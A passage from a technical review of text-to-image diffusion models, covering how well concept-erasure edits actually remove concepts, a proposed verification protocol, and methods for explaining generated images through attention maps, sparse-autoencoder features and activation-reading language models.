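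The pattern was weaker for five other targets, including cars, trees and snakes. Averaged over four methods, the share of related concepts preserved fell only from 65% to 59% as the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. On FLUX, removing a concept with ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of related concepts but at least 95% of unrelated ones. So the damage also occurs in a diffusion transformer, though Wang and colleagues could not measure the overlap there.

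### Could finer features escape the limit?

Some of the damage comes from the SAE rather than the generator. Because the SAE limits how many features can be active at once, similar concepts tend to share features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that removing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also degrades flowers in cartoon style. They train their SAE to give pictures of the same concept similar features and pictures of different concepts dissimilar ones, even when the concepts share a style, as cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers do. The new SAE removed the cartoon dogs with little effect on the flowers, and its advantage over earlier methods was largest when the concept to remove was similar to the concepts to keep.

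The theorem may not apply to a better SAE in the same way, even though the SAE leaves the generator's activations unchanged, because the overlap depends on where and how researchers measure it. For castles it was 0.27 at step 25 and 0.77 at step 10. For cats it was 0.77 in the middle block and 0.36 in one of the upsampling blocks. Averaging over the whole image also discards details that an SAE can use, since it processes each region separately.

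Two concepts can also lie close together and still differ reliably in one direction, which may be why a small classifier could tell pet breeds apart in the *Revelio* study. Finer features could use such differences and do less damage than the estimated overlap suggests. They cannot help where the network has no separate information about the two concepts, or where the unwanted concept is part of what the user wants to keep. Nobody has yet tested the SAE by Kim and colleagues, SAEmnesia or Concept Acupuncturist on the indirect prompts and related concepts used by Wang and colleagues.

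Those tests also cover only objects, so they don't show a medical publisher that wants to block pornography but keep anatomy charts how much the two overlap in its generator. The publisher could estimate the overlap before removing anything, since the calculation needs only the unedited model and about 50 prompts per concept.

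## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

Suppose an engineer edits a generator's weights to remove churches, and the edited model draws a field when asked for a church. The edit may have destroyed the model's knowledge of churches, or it may have only broken the link between the word "church" and that knowledge. The picture would look the same in either case. A run-time block such as SAeUron leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a verifier mainly needs to check edits to the weights.

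If a model is prompted for a removed concept and draws a coherent picture of something else, that proves little about whether the concept is gone. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a random string of letters.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's influence so that the model generates something else, although it could still generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit leaves the prompt's influence intact but makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt.

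Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model draws picture $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the prompt $c$ fits that picture. Avoidance changes $p(c \mid x)$ for the word "church", while destruction lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of a church, and either can make the model stop drawing churches on request.

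Avoidance and destruction should produce different results in other tests. After avoidance, the model should still generate churches when given a cue other than the word, such as a half-finished picture of one. When prompted with the word, it should produce varied replacements, because the prompt no longer steers it towards anything in particular. Other concepts should be little affected. After destruction, no cue should bring churches back. The prompt still steers the model towards the place where churches used to be, so it should repeatedly settle on the same nearby alternative, and similar concepts may be damaged.

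### Finishing a picture that the original model began

Lu and colleagues tested seven concept-removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, and three painters' styles. UCE rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats a similar edit to remove what is left of the concept. ESD-x fine-tunes only cross-attention, while ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net more broadly. STEREO trains the model against inputs that still produce the concept. Gradient ascent trains the network to be worse at denoising pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts that change from the original weights.

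In the most informative test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. Another test adds extra random noise after each step, so that generation can depart from its usual path. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should not have affected.

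| Method | Plain prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
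| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The classifier recognises the object in 78% of pictures drawn entirely by the original model. With UCE, running just five steps with the original model brings the object back more than half as often as that, which fits avoidance. With gradient ascent, the classifier recognises the object only 1.1% of the time, but the edited model draws other concepts recognisably only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE.

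The entanglement limit predicts some damage to related concepts, but it hardly explains why removing golf balls should harm churches. Gradient ascent may be an imprecise edit. If so, a model could fail to finish a picture of a church because of general damage, even if the edit hadn't removed the concept. To check this, a verifier should also have the edited model finish pictures of concepts it was supposed to keep. Lu and colleagues measured those concepts only on plain prompts.

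The half-finished picture also contains information about the object. If the original model ran 49 of the 50 steps, almost any denoising network could finish the church. The low figures for gradient ascent and Task Vector show that five steps are not enough to force the object to appear. But these methods train the network to move away from the object, which is different from never having learned it. The best comparison would be a model trained without any pictures of the concept, but a verifier could train one only at a small scale.

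### Why the ranking depends on the test

Each test reaches the removed concept by a different route, and each method blocks some routes better than others. Task Vector blocks the concept better than STEREO when the model finishes a partial picture, but worse when the test adds extra noise. RECE does better than ESD-u with extra noise but worse on half-finished pictures. A half-finished picture supplies a layout that the image-processing layers can continue with little help from the prompt. UCE, RECE and ESD-x change only cross-attention, so they leave most of those layers untouched.

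The result also depends on how much help the model gets before the handover. With a handover after 5 steps, STEREO looks almost as thorough as gradient ascent, but with one after 10 steps, the object returns in 21.2% of pictures. Testing only the earlier handover would have missed this.

Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of a picture of the concept and had each edited model fill the gap. They computed CLIP scores inside the mask, where the original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores are more useful than the classifier's results. The classifier still recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the filled pictures, but this is weak evidence about the models because the classifier was given the whole picture and the mask covered only 19% of it. Task Vector, which had resisted most other tests, filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

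The extra-noise figures probably overstate the effect of noise. For each prompt, the researchers made 24 pictures at different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. If a model drew the object in 1% of independent attempts, at least one of 24 attempts would succeed 21% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore give the plain prompt 24 attempts too. A more practical side result is that erased concepts appeared in 13% to 20% of pictures for UCE and the two versions of ESD with a standard sampler that adds a normal amount of noise at each step. A verifier who tests only a sampler without added noise could miss a concept that ordinary users will see.

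Searches over inputs also recover many erased concepts, although extra noise sometimes succeeds where they fail.

The researchers gradually increased the strength of each edit to see what replaces an erased concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while ESD produced varied images, as expected from the two mechanisms. This is supporting evidence at most, because an edit that redirects "cat" to "dog" would also produce a consistent replacement without destroying anything.

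In the final version of the study, Lu and colleagues added a test in which a small classifier, trained on latents, steers generation towards the concept. This test brought back traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so a verifier would need to show that the classifier cannot produce the concept with a model that was never trained on it. The researchers conclude that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance.

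### An audit without a prompt

Verifiers can also leave the prompt out entirely. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, adapt a test by Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, who had argued that existing methods hide concepts instead of removing them. The adapted audit works as follows:

1. The original model draws a picture of the concept.
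2. The auditor encodes it as a latent and adds noise, to the level of a generation that is 40% complete.
3. The edited model removes the noise with an empty prompt.
4. The auditor scores how far the result still resembles the original model's pictures of the concept.

Deng and colleagues describe this as auditing internal representations. The test bypasses the prompt, but both of its scores come from finished pictures, so it measures what the network can do with a noisy latent and does not read the activations. The latent also reveals much more than in the tests by Lu and colleagues, where the original model completed only 10% or 20% of the process. A network might therefore restore a church from its partly visible outline even if it encodes little information about churches.

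The Concept Confidence Score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the resulting image belongs with the original model's images rather than the edited model's. A low score is meant to indicate that the concept is gone. But a classifier trained to tell two models apart may respond to a general change in colour or sharpness, so a classifier trained to detect the concept itself would be a better test.

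The Concept Retrieval Score is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues define it for erased concepts as

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i), f(u_i))\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the result of the test, $u_i$ is a picture that the edited model draws on its own, and $f$ extracts image features. A cosine is at most 1, and $\arctan(1)$ is $\pi/4$, so this score cannot exceed 0.5. Deng and colleagues report scores up to 0.85, so they must have calculated it differently. They describe it as similarity to a picture of the concept, which would make high scores bad, yet they treat high scores as good. Readers should give it little weight until they have seen the calculation.

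### Building the audit into the edit

Deng and colleagues use the idea behind the audit to train their own erasure method, AVCE. They argue that editing cross-attention alone cannot remove a concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cross-attention weights that process the prompt make up only 2.23% of the U-Net. AVCE therefore also edits self-attention.

For each concept, it finds the regions that change most when the prompt names the concept, and averages their activations into a direction $v$. It then shrinks the self-attention weights along that direction. For a single concept, the new weights are

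$$W' = W\,(I + \kappa\,v v^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. If $\kappa = 1$ and $v$ has length 2, the layer's response to $v$ falls to a fifth, and its response to directions at right angles stays the same.

Fine-tuning then adds an internal check. The researchers temporarily put the original cross-attention weights back and compare the network's predictions for the concept and for an empty prompt:

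$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon'(\text{concept}) - \epsilon'(\text{empty}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the prediction with the original cross-attention restored. A large difference means that the rest of the network still responds to the concept when the prompt reaches it by the usual route. Training reduces the difference, while another term preserves the response to neutral prompts.

Under Lu and colleagues' definitions, making "church" equivalent to an empty prompt is avoidance, even if it happens deeper in the network. Shrinking self-attention is the part that could make the model less likely to generate churches when it has no prompt. The published comparisons do not separate the two effects.

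The next table gives results for removing ten objects at once. The comparison figure in each row is the best result among the other methods, leaving out UCE and RECE on SDXL, where the edited models collapsed.

| Measure | SDXL, best other method | SDXL, AVCE | FLUX, best other method | FLUX, AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects still recognised on plain prompts | 64.3% | 8.2% | 75.7% | 16.3% |
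| Concept Confidence Score | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

AVCE does far better on both measures, and its other pictures are similar in quality to those of most rivals. It is also quick, taking 15 minutes to remove one concept from SDXL and 17 minutes to remove 20.

The rival methods had already failed with plain prompts, so their poor audit scores are not evidence of concepts that an ordinary test would have missed. The study provides better evidence in an example on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where methods that blocked disguised requests for golf balls still failed the audit.

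### Does training against an audit weaken it?

Training against an audit makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all edits really remove their concept, and 95% of those pass an audit. If 10% of the edits that only hide the concept also pass, a pass raises the probability of real removal from 50% to 90%. If developers have trained their edits to pass, and 80% of those that only hide the concept now pass, a pass raises the probability only to 54%. A failed audit also becomes less conclusive, because the probability of real removal after a failure rises from 5% to 20%.

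AVCE's training does not use the two audit scores directly, so the training and the audit overlap only partly. Deng and colleagues also tested AVCE with three published methods that search for prompts that bring a removed concept back. These searches succeeded 12% to 19% of the time against AVCE, and at least 65% of the time against every rival method that they could test. This is evidence that AVCE is robust, but its training also includes a search of the space of encoded prompts, so these tests are not fully independent either. Kowalczuk and colleagues had the same difficulty with memorised images.

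Developers have good reason to train against known weaknesses, since an edit that ignores them will probably fail. Verifiers therefore need to withhold some tests from developers. For AVCE, these could use masked pictures, extra noise or further training of the edited model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one audit and did not test whether further training restores the concept. That test matters because Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Erased or Dormant?* that concepts removed with UCE and ESD often return after light further training.

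### Reading the activations of an edited model

A verifier can also examine the activations directly. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a small student project by Ellement, removed cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and trained an SAE on one layer of the edited model. It then calculated a direction for each animal by taking the average features for prompts about that animal and subtracting the average features for generic prompts.

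After the edit, the cosine similarity between the directions for cats and dogs rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and between those for dogs and animals in general from 0.59 to 0.87. This suggests that the edit blurred the distinctions between several animals, but the evidence is weak. The "before" figures come from a different SAE, trained on a model without Van Gogh's style, so some of the change may come from the SAE. Its reconstructions were also poor enough to turn a dog into blobs of fur, eyes and paws.

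Even with a perfect SAE, this test could miss knowledge that survives the edit. If the word "cat" no longer activates the model's knowledge of cats, prompts about cats will produce generic activations even if that knowledge is intact. The internal scores that Xiahou and colleagues use to measure precision have the same limit, because they also compare activations for prompts. A more revealing test would be to have the original model begin a picture of a cat, then record the edited model's activations as it finishes the picture. If a probe can still distinguish cats from dogs in those activations, the edited model still processes some information specific to cats, although part of that information may come from the half-finished picture.

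### A protocol for verifying removal

The tests below start with those that take the least work. A verifier who is only checking whether the concept is gone can stop at the first failed test, but one who wants to find out how the edit works should run them all.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain and indirect prompts, with several samplers | Ordinary users can still get the concept | The concept may survive without its name |
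| 2. Related and unrelated concepts | The edit caused wider damage, which may explain later passes | Damage to concepts not on the list |
| 3. Pictures begun by the original model, at several handover points | The edited model can continue the concept from visual cues | Other cues may work |
| 4. Masked pictures, scored only inside the mask | The surroundings are enough to bring the concept back | The model may need a different context |
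| 5. Extra noise, against an equal number of ordinary attempts | The concept lies close to the usual course of generation | It may lie further away |
| 6. Searches over inputs, with the same effort on a model that lacks the concept | Some input still reaches the concept | A different search may succeed |
| 7. Probes on activations during test 3 | Information about the concept is still readable | The probe may miss it, or the layer may be the wrong one |
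| 8. Further training, compared with a model that never knew the concept | The edited model relearns suspiciously fast | Another kind of training may restore it |

The second test comes early because a broken model passes almost every other test. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, UCE and RECE reduced recognition of erased objects on SDXL to zero, but only because the edited models no longer produced usable pictures.

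The last test matters most when a company releases the weights. If users can only send prompts to a hosted service, the first two tests and the searches over typed prompts are the most relevant. None of the image tests is suitable for content that is illegal to generate, so a verifier would have to test lawful concepts instead, and a pass would be weaker evidence that the illegal content is gone.

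Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) point out in *eval-unlearn* that published results are hard to compare because test conditions differ. Their software runs 12 erasure methods and nine measures in one system and saves the full settings with every score. Its measures cover prompts, searches, picture quality and the concepts that should remain, so a verifier would have to add tests 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

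A verification report should state:

- the exact model, the edit and its settings, and which tests the developers used in training;
- how the verifier defined the concept, and how often the classifier was wrong on pictures with and without it;
- the prompts, sampler, guidance strength and handover points;
- the number of pictures, the attempts per prompt, and any rule for choosing among them;
- the original model's score on every test, and the results of the comparison models;
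- each result separately, because an average could hide the one route that still works.

Verifiers should also limit their conclusions to what they tested. If no churches appear in 500 independently generated images, a verifier can be 95% confident that the model produces churches less than 0.6% of the time for those prompts and settings. The verifier can report that figure but can't conclude from it that the model has forgotten churches.

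## Explaining an image to the person who asked for it

Verifiers write their reports for specialists. Most users of an image generator will never read one, but they may still ask why a picture came out the way it did. Someone who asks for "a red apple on a wooden table" and gets a red table wants to know which word caused the problem and how to change the prompt.

People other than the requester have different questions. A moderator needs to know which part of a picture triggered a flag, and whether that part shows forbidden content. A person who finds their own face in a generated picture wants to know where the likeness came from. The user may have typed that person's name, added a LoRA trained on photographs of them, or prompted a model that had memorised a photograph of them. A regulator cares more about how often a company's explanations are right than about any single picture.

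A company's records can answer some of these questions. If the logged prompt includes the person's name, nobody needs to study activations to explain the likeness. Examining the network's internals is useful for explaining what the records leave out, such as how one word affected several objects.

### Plausible or faithful

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the image. A map that highlights the apple for the word "apple" is plausible, but anyone could draw it by looking at the finished image, so it may not be faithful.

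One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to intervene on whatever it names, such as a word or a feature, and see how the image changes. Another is to produce a second explanation without using the activations, for instance from the finished image alone. If the second explanation is just as good, the original could be a guess.

### Maps of words and regions

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, made the best-known maps of which word shaped which region. Their method, DAAM, works on U-Nets. For word $k$, it adds up the cross-attention weights from every layer, attention head and denoising step:

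$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the map of weights that head $\ell$ of layer $i$ gives the word at step $t_j$, enlarged to the size of the picture. To get an outline, the user keeps every pixel whose total is at least a chosen fraction of the highest total. If the highest total is 50 and the fraction is 0.4, a pixel needs a total of at least 20.

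The researchers generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from ordinary captions and outlined the objects by hand. For common objects, the DAAM outlines averaged an intersection over union of 64.8% with the hand-drawn ones, which means two outlines of equal size would share about 79% of their area. Marking the whole picture scored 20.4%. CLIPSeg, a segmentation network that uses only the picture and the word, scored 78.6%. Since a network with no access to the generator can score higher than DAAM, a high score shows only that a map locates the object.

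Fifty people also rated how well the maps reflected words of different kinds. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs nearer to "fair". Such ratings can measure only plausibility, which Tang and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate.

Their experiments with adjectives come closer to testing faithfulness. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When the researchers replaced "rusty" with "wooden", keeping the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout, the shed turned wooden too. The word did affect the wider area its map had highlighted, even though that area would count as an error in a segmentation score.

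Maps can also help a user whose picture is missing something they asked for. Stable Diffusion often draws only one of the animals for "a giraffe and a zebra". In 1,000 prompts that each named two objects, both objects appeared in at least 72% of pictures when their maps overlapped little, but in at most 36% when the maps overlapped heavily. Heavy overlap is a useful warning sign, though these figures do not show that it causes the failure.

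A single map can still mislead. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes maps for the word "carrot" on a picture of a carrot and an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot", the map covered the carrot, but with "a purple carrot" it moved to the eggplant. A user who saw only the second map might think that the network confuses the two vegetables, but comparing the maps for both prompts shows that the colour word moved the attention.

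DAAM also gives every attention head equal weight, although some heads respond more to a given concept than others. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore proposes selecting heads by their relevance to the concept.

### Maps for diffusion transformers

The joint attention of a diffusion transformer also gives word-to-region weights, but only for words in the prompt. Adding a word to get its map would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoid this by adding concepts that take in information without passing any on:

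1. Encode each concept, such as "dragon" or "sky", in the same way as a prompt word.
2. In each joint attention layer, let the concepts collect information from the image patches and from each other. The patches and the prompt ignore the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
3. Compare the layer's output for each patch, $o_x$, with its output for each concept, $o_c$. The map is $\text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$, where the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.
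4. Average the maps over several layers. The researchers used the last 10 of the 18 layers that process text and image with separate weights.

With a fast version of FLUX, the method scored 71.0% on 4,276 photographs that mostly showed one object, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention weights and 64.6% for DAAM on SDXL. On photographs with several kinds of object, the scores were 51.4%, 27.0% and 11.0%, respectively. The improvement comes largely from using the layers' outputs instead of the attention weights.

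The researchers added noise to real photographs and ran the network on those, so the scores cannot show why FLUX draws what it does. DINO, a vision network that doesn't generate pictures, scored 69.4% on the first test. The added concepts are also designed not to affect the picture, so their maps show what can be read from the activations, not what caused the picture.

A user should also choose the list of concepts carefully. If the list contains only "dragon" and "sky" and the picture shows a cat, every patch still divides its score between those two. Including general concepts such as "background" reduces this problem but does not remove it.

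In some transformers, attention to the prompt's words is a poor guide to what controls the picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen-Image, whose text encoder wraps the prompt in the formatting of a chat message. On a set of short prompts, 76% of the attention from image to text went to five formatting tokens, which don't describe the requested object. On much longer prompts, the share was 29%.

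The researchers then generated an apple and a banana, and copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying first the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana, but starting with those that attended least turned the apple into a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads. In their account, the prompt's meaning enters the image patches in the first block, the formatting tokens get it from the patches in the second, and later blocks use it from there.

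The fruit experiment used a single denoising step, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. When the 360 heads that attended most to the prompt's words were switched off during the last 80% of the steps, accuracy on the short prompts fell only from 76.1% to 74.7%. A map built from those heads could look convincing and still describe a part of the network that hardly matters at those steps. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 do not use chat formatting, so they will not show exactly the same pattern.

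### Features with example pictures

A sparse autoencoder can list the features active in a picture, each with a name and the image patches that activate it most strongly. The patches may be more useful to a moderator than the name. If a nudity feature is active on a marble statue and its example patches include other statues, the moderator has good reason to suspect a false alarm.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a fuller set of evidence for each feature: a picture that activates it strongly, a coloured overlay showing where, a picture that barely activates it, and two reconstructions, one with the feature weakened and one with it strengthened. A model writes one sentence about what the feature represents. To test that sentence, a model uses it to predict which of two new pictures activates the feature more.

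Guessing would be right half the time in that test, so only a score well above 50% supports a description. The description "something red" could also pass the test for a feature that responds to red fabric if the other picture contains no red. A red dress and a red car would make a harder pair.

A reader can use this evidence to check whether the examples have something in common, whether the overlay falls on the right object, and whether the reconstructions change as the description predicts. It doesn't show whether the list is complete, because the cause of an odd detail may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained.

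A list such as "dress, red fabric, street" also resembles a caption that a vision model could write from the finished picture. To show that the list is more than a caption, the company would need to run the same control as for steering and find that removing a listed feature changes the named thing more than removing an unrelated feature does.

### Answers in plain language

Maps and feature lists take some practice to read. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), that answers questions about unfinished pictures in ordinary sentences.

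At a chosen denoising step, a block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produces 1,024 activations, one for each patch in a 32 by 32 grid. A small convolutional network shrinks the grid to 8 by 8 and converts each of the 64 results into the format that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, uses for words. These replace 64 placeholder words in front of the question, and the language model writes the answer. The researchers trained the small network together with a LoRA for the language model and left the image generator unchanged. For each of the three denoising steps they studied, training took about nine days on one data-centre graphics processor.

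Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the 2.5 million training questions and answers. To remove questions that anyone could guess, the researchers had the model answer each picture-specific question without the prompt or picture. They replaced about 89,000 questions that it answered correctly and with enough confidence.

The table gives the share of answers at step 6 of 28 that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct. The vision model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, received the preview decoded at that step.

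| Source of the answer | Details stated in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO | 55.3% | 66.6% |
| Vision model | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| DAO without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |

Despite DAO's lead, more than a third of the answers about open details were right even without activations, so guessing often works. A user who receives a correct answer cannot tell whether it came from the activations or from knowledge of what pictures usually look like. A third of DAO's answers about open details were wrong, and the user cannot detect the errors from the fluent wording.

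For details stated in the prompt, a company should consult the prompt. A language model given only that text answered about 80% to 90% of questions about those details correctly. DAO is more useful for details the prompt left open, where it also outperformed a vision model given both the prompt and the preview. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were already nearly as accurate at step 6 as at later steps, while its answers about colour and clothing improved a lot after that.

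These answers describe what the picture will show, such as "The door is blue," but don't explain why the door is blue. To get closer to causes, the researchers used DAO to change pictures and find the components responsible for an attribute.

To steer the generator, the researchers trained a LoRA for it until DAO gave the answer they wanted, such as "Pencil" to the question "What medium is the image made in?" Under the tightest limit on how much the image could change, this method succeeded in 41% of cases and Concept Sliders in 17%. Replacing DAO with the vision model lowered the rate to 16%, so the gain came from reading the activations. DAO did best on seven of the eight attributes. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, where it succeeded in 31% of cases and Concept Sliders in 44%. The researchers chose each method's strength on the same 32 prompts per attribute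 that they used for the final scores, so all the rates are probably somewhat too high.

To find which components affect an attribute, they generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They used DAO's answers to rank 1,375 attention and MLP components, then copied the outputs of the highest-ranked ones from one generation into the other, a form of activation patching. Copying the top four changed the attribute in 45 of 80 pairs (56%), compared with 8% for four random components and 33% for four chosen with the vision model. Copying the top 32 from DAO's ranking changed it in 86% of cases.

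Some of the top components matter for almost any picture, especially the MLP in the first block. To test whether the ranking is specific to an attribute, the researchers trained LoRAs on only the top eight components for that attribute, which produced the wanted change in 34% of pictures. Training on the top eight for a different attribute produced it in 17%, and training on random components in 8%, so the ranking is partly specific to the attribute. This is the best causal evidence for any of the three kinds of explanation, but it supports the ranking of components, not each sentence that DAO writes.

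The study covers one generator, with one training run for each of the three steps, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the main results and had also written the training answers. Gemini agreed with it on at least 90% of DAO's answers, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and no humans checked their judgments. The researchers also filtered sexual and other unsafe prompts out of much of the training data, so DAO's accuracy on the pictures that moderators most need to ask about is unknown.

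### When the reader knows too much

A language model that explains another network also uses its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods for putting the activations of language models into words. With Llama 3, the best method answered 64% of factual questions correctly, the same share as Llama 3 given the original text instead of the activations. When the explaining model had knowledge that the other model lacked, its answers often came from that knowledge.

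DAO passes a stricter version of this test, since it beat models that had the prompt, the preview or both. But it beat them on average, and an individual answer about something typical could still be a guess. To find out, a tester could train an image generator to do something unusual, such as putting doctors in green coats, and ask DAO what color the coat is while the picture is still too blurred to show it. If DAO answers "white", it is relying on what doctors usually wear. DAO may need retraining on the altered generator, so the tester should first check that it still answers ordinary questions well.

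### What user studies have found

The few user studies of these explanations mostly measure learning or opinions. The largest discussed here had 56 participants and tested *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), an interactive website that shows how Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture. The website substantially helped non-experts learn, but someone who understands the general process may still not know why a particular picture went wrong.

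Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a display of DAAM maps at each denoising step and tested it with eight people with backgrounds in machine learning, visualisation or image generation. Median ratings for the timeline, the phase display and understanding of the process were at least 4 out of 5. Most participants also recognised four phases in the generation of a bird on a branch. However, the software always divides the process into four, so this result shows that people could read the display but not that the network works in four phases. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the maps as proof of causation.

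Users can also learn by changing the prompt and comparing the results, which requires no access to activations. Participants who tried *PromptMap* (2025), a tool that arranges variants of a prompt and their pictures side by side, said that it helped them understand how wording affects the image. This kind of explanation is faithful in that the user changes a cause and sees the effect, but it is less precise than it looks. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to the input could produce a very different picture, so a user should repeat the comparison from several starting points before attributing a difference to a word.

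None of these results shows that an explanation helps a moderator decide correctly or gives a person shown in a picture a true account of it. A better study would give some participants the real explanation and others one taken from a different picture. Each participant would predict how the picture changes when a word or feature is removed, and the researchers would then generate that version to check. If both groups predicted equally well, the real explanation would have added nothing, however highly people rated it.
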